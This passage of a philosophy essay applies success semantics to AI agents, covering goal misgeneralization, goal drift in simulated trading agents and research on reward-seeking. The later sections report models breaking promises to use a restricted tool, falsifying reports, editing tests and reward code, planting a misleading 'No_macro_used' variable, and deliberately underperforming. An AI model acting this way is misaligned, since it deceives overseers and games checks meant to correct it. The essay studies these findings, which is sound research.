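| The same, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The edited states may not be exactly beliefs or desires. Marking a square as one the agent will never use might work like a belief that the square is blocked or like a decision to avoid it. But after a successful edit, the agent still got the boxes onto the targets by different means, which is better evidence of a goal than always running right.

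A goal like this also lets success semantics compare several actions that depend on the same representation. The agent's representation of a wall can make it push one box up and another to the left, and both pushes succeed only if the wall is where the agent represents it. The agent's only goal is still to get boxes onto targets, so we can't vary the desire as freely as we did with the person at the bakery, but we can vary the box, the target and the route.

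### Policies with habits and no goal

The CoinRun agent might have no goal, only a collection of habits, such as jumping at obstacles and otherwise pressing right. Shah and colleagues allow for this, since their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the model to represent a goal or have a desire. They treat a goal as a task that the model's behaviour can be viewed as solving well, and the same behaviour can fit several goals at once.

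Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish goals from habits. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. With equal odds to begin with, the probability that a path $\tau$ comes from a goal-directed agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}$$

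where $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ averages over possible goals and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ averages over possible rules. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999. Paths that mostly wandered at random had a probability of about 0.07.

This shows that the method can distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, but it doesn't rule out that the agent acts from habit rather than a goal. The rules in the comparison could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty space. A large network that sees the whole maze could have much more complex habits, and these might produce the same paths as a goal.

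There is some evidence for such habits in the maze-solving mouse. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would go to the cheese or to the corner, with 82.4% accuracy, whereas always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, helped to predict the mouse's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. An efficient cheese-seeker's choice should depend on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. The mouse may simply tend to approach cheese that is close in a straight line and otherwise head up and to the right.

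In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with many chests and few keys. In mazes with more keys than it could use, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. We could explain this by saying that it wanted keys and falsely believed the pictures were keys, or, without attributing a desire or a belief, by saying that it had a habit of moving towards anything that looked like a key.

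If a policy has only habits, success semantics is much less able to determine what it believes. We could give each habit its own standard of success, so that approaching cheese succeeds when the mouse reaches cheese. The eleven channels could then still mark the cheese's position, correctly or incorrectly. But we need a reason to describe the habit as approaching *cheese*. We could equally describe it as going to whatever square the channels mark, and then the mouse succeeds even when the square is empty. The mouse's training favours the first description, but if we rely on training, the content comes from the history of learning instead of a present desire.

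One could also say that such policies have no beliefs, only states that trigger movements. This seems right for the original robot at the fork, which has one state and one response. It seems too strict for the mouse, whose channels guide it along different paths to whatever location they mark, and even more so for the Sokoban agent. These cases probably differ by degree. The more ways a policy has of reaching the same outcome, and the more outcomes it can pursue using the same internal states, the fewer candidates there are for what those states represent.

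A single agent can also have goals in some respects and habits in others. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The language model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that this sometimes interfered with the task in the prompt. If the model took the key because it thought there might be a door, it had a false belief about the grid, but if it was just drawn to keys, we can't infer anything about its beliefs from the detour.

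## The view that a goal written in a prompt is a language agent's desire

The language model in the grid went after a useless key, but its assigned goal was clear, because the researchers had written in its prompt that it should reach a particular square. Perhaps this text is the system's desire. If so, we can find out what the system wants by reading the prompt, without inferring it from behaviour or searching for a reward.

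### How a language agent works

A language agent is a program built around a language model. The model turns text into more text and retains nothing between calls. The program adds a written goal, a text file that serves as memory, tools for acting, and a loop. In each round, the program puts the goal, some memories and the latest observations into a prompt, and the model outputs a description of the next action. The program then carries out that action, such as editing a file or moving a robot, and adds the result to the memory.

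Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory, and the program records the agent's observations as English sentences. A language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without receiving any reward, the agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning.

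### The case for the written goal

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's desire is a sentence in its memory beginning "You desire that". They think this fits most theories of desire. The party planner tends to act in ways that would produce a party if its observations were correct, which is roughly what dispositional theories require. Jerry Fodor's theory requires a state that has content and causes behaviour in the way common sense expects, and the stored sentence seems to qualify. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that a sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role the program gives it.

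Suppose a language agent drives the robot at the fork. Its goal is "Deliver the parcels", and its memory contains the sentence "There is a parcel in the left-hand corridor". It turns left. If we change the goal to "Keep away from the parcels", it turns right. Both turns succeed if the parcel is on the left, so we can use Whyte's method of varying the desire, which we couldn't use with the original robot.

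The written goal also passes three of the four tests for the desire role. It is part of the agent, if the agent includes the program and its files as well as the network. It combines with the stored sentences to cause action, and it goes unsatisfied if the parcels stay where they are. The remaining test is whether it has a satisfaction condition that doesn't presuppose the contents of the agent's beliefs.

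### Why the words need content first

The written goal seems to fail this test, for the following reasons:

1. Success semantics works out what a belief is about from what would satisfy the desire behind the action. The robot's memory is about a parcel only if delivering parcels would satisfy its desire.
2. The proposed desire is a string of characters. Delivering parcels satisfies it only if "parcels" means parcels.
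3. The word means this to the person who typed it, but the robot's behaviour depends on what the word does inside the model.
4. If something inside the model connects the word with parcels, it is a representation of parcels. Success semantics was supposed to explain how the agent's representations get their content.

Suppose two robots are controlled by different language models, one trained on ordinary English and the other on text in which "parcel" and "pillow" are swapped. If both are given the same written goal containing the word "parcel", the first robot looks for parcels and the second for pillows. Since the written goals are identical, the difference must come from how the models process the word.

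Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that natural language sentences are "clearly semantically evaluable", meaning that they can be true or false, or satisfied or not. This is right, but it is also true of a shopping list. A programmer could make the robot's memory store the opposite of each task and reverse it when reading. The file would contain "Keep away from the parcels", and the robot would deliver them. We could still translate the file, but only by finding out what the robot does with the sentences in it.

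The objection allows that language agents have desires. It shows only that a written goal can't be the desire from which success semantics starts.

### Borrowed meanings

One reply is that the words in a prompt already get their content from the people who use them. Lederman and Mahowald, who compare a model's text to a photocopy of human writing, point out that a meaningful sentence needs more than copied words. A program that picks words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance, as wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence. A language model's sentences are coherent because the model is sensitive to whether its training text made sense, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

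A goal written in a prompt is an easier case because a person wrote it. But agents also write their own plans, sometimes using names they have made up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent a new name for them and give true facts about them. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody in the training text had used it for him, its reference can't have come from there.

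Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the designers, the user or the reader could determine what the name refers to, and find problems with each. For instance, the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had generated the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intended to refer to him, but that would mean it has attitudes of its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the model has no such intentions, and they also deny that deferring to other speakers could replace them.

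Even if the goal can borrow its meaning from ordinary English, its content is only derived. By the standard of ordinary English, the robot that fetches pillows makes a mistake on every trip. That is a good reason to complain to whoever trained it, but it does little to explain how the robot finds pillows so reliably.

### A standing desire to do as asked

An employee who reads a note from their manager usually learns what the manager wants done without acquiring a new basic desire, because they already want to do what the manager asks. Training a model to follow instructions might similarly create a lasting desire to do as asked. That desire would explain why the model acts on a goal in its prompt, whereas a model trained only to predict text might respond to "Deliver the parcels" by writing the next line of a warehouse manual.

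But in that case the prompt gives the model a belief about what somebody wants, and the desire is a goal the model learned in training, not the written goal. The problem of content also remains, because we can't tell whether the robot has done as asked until we know what it was asked to do.

Evidence also suggests that models don't all have the same simple desire to obey. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, asked models to manage investments. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, told them to maximize profits, and a user message then told them to minimize carbon emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Each model did what somebody had asked, so a general desire to do as asked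 can't explain the difference.

Preferences other than the prompted goal also seem to affect what an agent does. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies agreement with the model's values as one of three main factors in whether coding agents depart from their instructions. If a prompted goal has to compete with values the model already has, it is at most one of the model's desires.

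### Assigning beliefs and desires together

A third reply does without a desire whose content comes first. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether it makes accurate predictions, applies in a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use.

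Saying that a person wants coffee lets us predict that they will buy some, stop after several cups and perhaps want more tomorrow, and this is far easier than predicting their behavior from atomic physics. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has little predictive power, because we have no independent way to tell when it wants to. ELIZA, an early chatbot, might convince someone for an hour that it had a mind. Interpretationists would say that this person was wrong, because the hypothesis that ELIZA used a lookup table better predicts its mistakes.

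Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. It may then write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could explain these statements from the model's parameters, but it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor. The model can make some mistakes and contradict itself sometimes and still have this belief. If it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

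Interpretationism is closely related to success semantics. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something if they tend to do what would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they tend to do what would fulfil their desires if this belief and their others were true. These definitions are very similar to Whyte's two principles and are circular in the same way. Interpretationists accept the circularity and use the whole pattern of behaviour to choose between assignments of beliefs and desires.

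For example, one could say that the party planner wants nobody to come and believes that invitations and questions about activities keep people away. But we would need another strange belief to explain each new action, whereas the ordinary reading predicts them all. The planner's written goal also supports the ordinary reading, but only if we interpret its words as English, which is part of the same interpretation.

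I think this is the best of the three replies. Its drawback is that success semantics no longer derives the contents of beliefs from desires that already have content. Instead, it describes a relation that any good interpretation should respect, which is close to Dokic and Engel's position. The prompt is then strong evidence about what the agent wants, but we can conclude otherwise if the agent ignores its instructions.

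We can also use this method without deciding whether the agent really wants anything. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the models we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief just as interpretationists define a belief, but that he is stipulating the meaning of a new term, not offering a theory of belief. Someone who thinks real desires require consciousness could therefore agree that the planner quasi-desires a party. This avoids an argument about the word "desire", but we still need an interpretation to determine what the agent quasi-desires.

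### Evidence from games and coding

On this view, whether language models have attitudes depends on how organized their behaviour is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but find the evidence about their dispositions to act less clear.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split some money and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects it. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played as responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder if it had already played as proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

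The results fit other explanations too. ChatGPT-3 may have wanted money and come to believe that low offers fail, or it may have come to care more about the other player. A higher offer fits either combination of belief and desire, and it could also just be an effect of earlier numbers in the conversation.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a bug is in a certain file and wants to fix it. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. A user sets the agent's goals, a new session often starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. The first seems the least serious, because people also get goals from their employers, and a desire can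 guide action wherever it came from.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports that models' responses were generally inconsistent, though not simply random, when the researchers varied the set-up of an experiment.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess today needn't share any desires with one that wrote poetry yesterday. The other is that the model has a single goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. The second answer again attributes a standing desire to the model, and it needs evidence that this desire predicts the variations rather than merely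 accommodating them afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether models have beliefs and desires.

### A character who has the goal

Perhaps the model is only playing a character who wants to deliver parcels. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes text prediction as inferring the intentions behind a text and then applying them, which amounts to simulating an agent. On this reading, the words "Deliver the parcels" set up a story about a courier, and the model continues it.

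This would change the success conditions of the model's states. If the robot drives into an empty room, the courier has failed, but the model may have continued the story well. A state that makes the robot turn left would then be a belief about what such a courier would do next, and it could be true even if there were no parcel in the building.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar case, in which a novelist works out what each character would do given the character's beliefs and desires. They are tempted to say that the characters don't really have these attitudes, for the same reason a marionette doesn't. The puppeteer's thoughts about what the marionette will do are part of the explanation of everything it does.

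A language model may not be a puppeteer in this sense. If it has thoughts about how the courier would behave, and these explain each turn, the courier has no desires of its own. If the model has no such thoughts, there is no puppeteer, and this argument gives no reason to deny that the agent wants to deliver parcels.

A model imitating a competent courier would also look in the next room when the first one was empty, so success at the task doesn't show whether the model wants the parcels delivered or is continuing a story about a courier. It would help to give the model a history in which the courier had been doing the job badly. A model that wants the parcels delivered should correct the earlier mistakes, while one continuing a story might well keep making them.

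### Traders under pressure

Researchers have run an experiment like this in studies of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal, which was either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Over 30 rounds of trading, the models received news stories and e-mails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct order to change. The researchers repeated each test 20 times.

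They measured drift as

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into suitable companies when there was no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. A negative result counts as 0. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one greatly reduced the drift. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, such as those citing the needs of pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

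In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which included 64 rounds of pursuing profit. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with equally long filler text. This produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such examples. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though many of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

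Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with newer models, mostly from 2025. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the others showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models returned to that goal after a similar takeover.

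The copying fits the idea that some models continue a character, but an agent might also copy its earlier trades because it assumes it had a good reason for them. The recoveries count against the idea that models *only* continue whatever pattern they find, although a model could also recover because it is playing a trader who notices a mistake.

Another test by Menon and colleagues bears more directly on whether the written goal is the desire. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. If the written goal were the desire, replacing it should have replaced the desire in every model.

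### How stable a desire must be

Perrier and Bennett (2025) warn in *Position* against presuming that language agents can sustain coherent goals. But desires can be brief. Hunger ends with a meal, and people drop plans when they learn something new. A desire that lasts one session could be enough, particularly if each session is a separate agent.

Success semantics requires the desire to stay the same across the actions we compare. Suppose a trader has an internal state that makes it buy shares in a certain company. If the trader wants low emissions, the state might be a belief that the company is clean. If it wants profit, the state might be a belief that the company will make money. If the desire changes between purchases, we can't combine them to work out what the state is about.

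The desire should also survive changes that give the agent no reason to abandon it, such as a rewording of the same instruction. It should normally end when the agent has satisfied it or has a reason to stop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For instance, an agent assigned to check answers might keep rejecting good ones because it accepts only those beyond doubt. This agent may have a stable desire that differs from the one in its instructions.

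When a trading agent buys the wrong shares, we need to know whether its goal has changed or it has misjudged the company. Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals at the end of some runs. Models that drifted more were more likely to state the competing goal or a mixture of it and the original, which suggests that many of the bad purchases came from a change of goal. But in some of Menon and colleagues' longest tests, models recognized that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable companies, yet kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. The written goal controlled only some of what these models did, even though they had stable access to it.

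## Do language models act on beliefs about what is rewarded?

The trading agents' behaviour depended on more than the goal in their prompts. A lasting desire for reward might also influence a trained model, but it would have to work through the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call acting on such beliefs reward-seeking. Their graders include reward models in training, automatic checks in safety tests, and monitors that watch deployed models. A model can therefore be a reward-seeker in their sense even after its parameters are frozen and rewards can no longer change them.

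### Why good behaviour doesn't settle the question

Suppose a user wants working code and the grader runs tests that only working code can pass. A model that wants to help the user and a model that wants the grader's approval will both write working code. We can't tell them apart by that behavior, and training doesn't favor either one, because both get the same reward.

To tell them apart, we need a case where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple one. The prompt asks for, say, an odd number, but includes a hint that an even number will be rewarded. The researchers tried this on copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in training. A copy saved late in training followed the hint more often than one saved early. The later copy sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt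 warned that humans would review its reasoning, and in these cases it often seemed to persuade itself that the warning was a bluff.

However, a model can take an obvious hint as part of its instructions, or as a trap. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward this. Its choice looks like loyalty to users, but its reasoning suggests a desire for the grader's approval.

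Højmark and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt that the grader preferred one style of code and somebody else preferred another. The results varied with where in the prompt they put this statement, and models often ignored it unless told to think about it. The late o3 checkpoint did not follow the grader's preference more than the early one did. They conclude that the prompt method can't rank checkpoints, partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise and their main method showed a rise. This reason is weaker than the others, since two methods that disagree could both be wrong.

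### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Their main method changes the model's beliefs before the test. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other texts that treat some claim as true. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents for each claim. Some described a grader that gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, than to code with ordinary loops. The documents never showed an AI system responding to what the grader rewarded, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

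At first they changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and this didn't work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and started using comprehensions. Likewise, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and so change its behaviour even if it only wants to help users.

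Højmark and colleagues therefore test the grader's preferences against users' preferences. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'. A general tendency to use comprehensions can't explain the difference, because both copies would have it.

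Here the researchers vary the belief to try to find out what the model wants. This is roughly the reverse of Whyte's procedure with the bakery, which keeps the belief the same and varies the desire to find out what the belief is about.

### Measuring the gap

Let $p$ be the share of answers with some feature, such as comprehensions, from the copy in which the grader prefers that feature. Let $q$ be the share from the copy in which the other authority prefers it. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

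$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive gap favours the grader. If the two copies use comprehensions 90% and 60% of the time, the gap is $2.20 - 0.41$, or about 1.8. If the shares are 99% and 90%, the gap is larger, at about 2.4, though the shares differ by only nine percentage points. Using odds accounts for how little room a share close to 100% has to rise.

The gap measures which authority has more influence. It could be zero if the grader and the users influenced the model equally, or if neither influenced it at all. A third influence, such as the developer's published rules for the model, might also be stronger than both.

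### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They told the model whom to please, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to present this as its own aim. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

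On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. When the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, for instance, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new target least well. That is plausible, especially as training moved the gap towards users. If they are right, the method can miss a desire when a stronger one opposes it.

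A better check used two models that the team hadn't trained, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to reward both models for code that passed tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. With comprehensions as the feature, the average shift towards the grader was higher after this training, rising from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

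The invented documents didn't mention tests that a model could edit. If the training had taught gpt-oss-120b only to edit tests, we wouldn't expect it to start following a grader's preferences about lists. The larger shift suggests that the model had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

### A broken promise

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints of o3 from capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities and three features of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between other authorities changed much less.

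The growth was clear on the short Python problems, but on a set of tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users was only 17%.

Coding style is fairly trivial, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model can finish its work only by using a restricted tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these are swapped. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it.

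| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning. The difference came from the documents that described a grader who rewards honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. This would make sense if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

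In one run, the model recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, that honesty would make them fail, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. The researchers selected this example, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reasons this way. But a desire for the grader's approval would explain why the action depends on a belief about the grader.

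### Did the desire grow, or the memory?

The late checkpoint may simply have remembered the documents more often. On the ten sets of tasks that Højmark and colleagues added for o3, the share of the longest pieces of reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. They repeated their analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the claims correctly, and the grader's influence still appeared to grow. However, those answers made up at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets, and several sets had none.

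A related problem is that the models almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or European law preferred. A model that recalls only the grader's preference isn't choosing between two authorities. The growing gap could reflect a closer association between code and graders, which would make the models more likely to recall graders while coding. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they haven't done so.

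On the other hand, what a model remembers may depend on its desires. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled what European law preferred only 27% of the time after training on the conflicting documents, compared with 100% after training on only the documents about the law. It gave some of its wrong answers after recalling both preferences and considering what the leadership would like it to say. People also tend to notice information relevant to what they want, so controlling for memory may remove part of the desire's effect.

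Researchers also dispute whether the models really believe the documents. Slocum and colleagues found earlier that claims implanted this way affect related tasks and hold up under hostile questioning. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning didn't protect models against the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers and found only one sign that a model thought the implanted claims were fake, although a model can have doubts without writing them down.

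Shallow beliefs would probably make the measured gaps too small. A more serious problem would be if the documents created a habit, such as writing comprehensions whenever a task looks graded, without any belief about what the grader rewards. The growth in the gaps across o3's training is somewhat against this, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents, but later checkpoints might also form such habits more easily.

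### Representations of the grader

Researchers have also looked for representations of graders in models' internal activity. In its April 2026 system card (a testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions, and the descriptions referred to misleading whatever checked the code, though the model had written nothing about a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether this activity caused the model to add the variable.

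Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though the effects on its behaviour appear modest. Højmark and colleagues report that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activity found signs that the model was reasoning this way without saying so.

The causal evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of that model on coding tasks. The model showed more signs of being aware of a grader as training went on, mainly in tasks where Anthropic thought models were more likely to exploit one. Most of these signs suggested only a passive belief that a grader existed, and a smaller number suggested an attempt to exploit it.

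The team compared the model's activity on pairs of phrases, such as one about writing code and one about writing code that will be graded. They used the differences to suppress the representation of being graded while the model worked. The model then made fewer remarks about its own good conduct, drew attention to fewer minor decisions, and was less likely to announce that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, though its approach to the coding problems mostly stayed the same.

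These results suggest that a representation of being graded helps cause behaviour that graders reward. They don't show whether suppressing the representation removed a belief that a grader was present or a wish to please one, and the maze-solving mouse's "cheese vector" has the same ambiguity. The grading direction came from phrases that differed in whether grading was happening, so it more plausibly represents the belief. If so, something else in the model makes it act on that belief.

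That something need not be very flexible. A person may sit up straight whenever a teacher enters the room, without working out each time what the teacher will reward. The steering experiment changed whether the model represented itself as graded, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed the grader liked, so their experiment is better evidence for a desire that can combine with different beliefs.

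### Rewriting the reward

A model that wants a high reward could try to change the reward directly. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit. It could exploit the first by agreeing with users' political views, and a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to code that appeared to calculate its reward, a situation it hadn't encountered in training.

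The model rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that could have revealed what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of exploitable tasks, never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

Training on small exploits led to tampering, but only rarely. This fits Turner's prediction that standard training won't produce models that reliably tamper with their reward. But the low rate is only weak evidence about whether the models wanted reward, since a model that did might not have noticed the opportunity or might have expected to be caught. And the few models that did tamper could have been extending a habit of editing any file that prevented a good result.

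The study also shows why the meaning of "reward" matters. Rewriting the code would satisfy a desire for a higher number, but not a desire for the grader to judge the work favourably. Breaking the promise could satisfy either desire if the grader rewards finished tasks. The o3 results are therefore compatible with Turner's claim about the reward signal, because a model can care a great deal about a grader's judgement without wanting to replace the grader.

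### Wanting approval as an end or a means

A model might seek a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal from being trained away, just as a person might want an examiner's approval for its own sake or because it leads to a job. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives, because a model with either one does what it believes the grader rewards while the grader is watching.

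In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say the distinction may be hard to draw. They studied the same stretch of o3's training and found that the model increasingly reasoned about rewards and monitoring not mentioned in its tasks. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and often considered so many possibilities that its reasoning didn't explain its choice.

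In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't follow such obvious hints, because doing so would reveal its misalignment. Another participant replies that the checkpoint had never had safety training, so it had little reason to expect a penalty for revealing this. The reply seems right about this checkpoint, but the same behaviour might still be a bad strategy for a model that expected developers to retrain it.

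For success semantics, whether a model wants approval as an end or as a means makes little difference to its belief about the grader. If the model uses comprehensions to get approval, its action succeeds only if the grader likes comprehensions in either case. If approval is a means, success also requires that approval protects the model's further goal, but that is the subject of another belief. We could try to separate the two cases by implanting the belief that approval no longer affects later training. A model that wanted approval only as protection should then lose interest in it.

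### Reflexes, context and safety training

A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author finds that models in everyday use keep up some annoying habits even after acknowledging that the user dislikes them. A model trying to please its user, or even to please a careless judge acting for the user, should stop. The author accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing Højmark and colleagues, but doubts that this explains most of what users see.

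Both kinds of behaviour could exist in one model. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking may depend on context, and apply their conclusions only to the coding tasks they tested. Anthropic found few signs of grader awareness when its own staff used the model. When Anthropic made training prompts look more like ordinary use, the rewarded habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So grader awareness can't be the only reason the model behaves differently in training than it does elsewhere.

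The o3 checkpoints also differ from the released model, which had been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, between the late checkpoint and the released model, reasoning about rewards and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempted models to falsify logs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Both rose in a test of whether models would deliberately do badly on questions, the reasoning from 23.5% to 54.5% and the misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the first result is ambiguous, because the model may have acquired better motives or just stopped writing its reasoning down.

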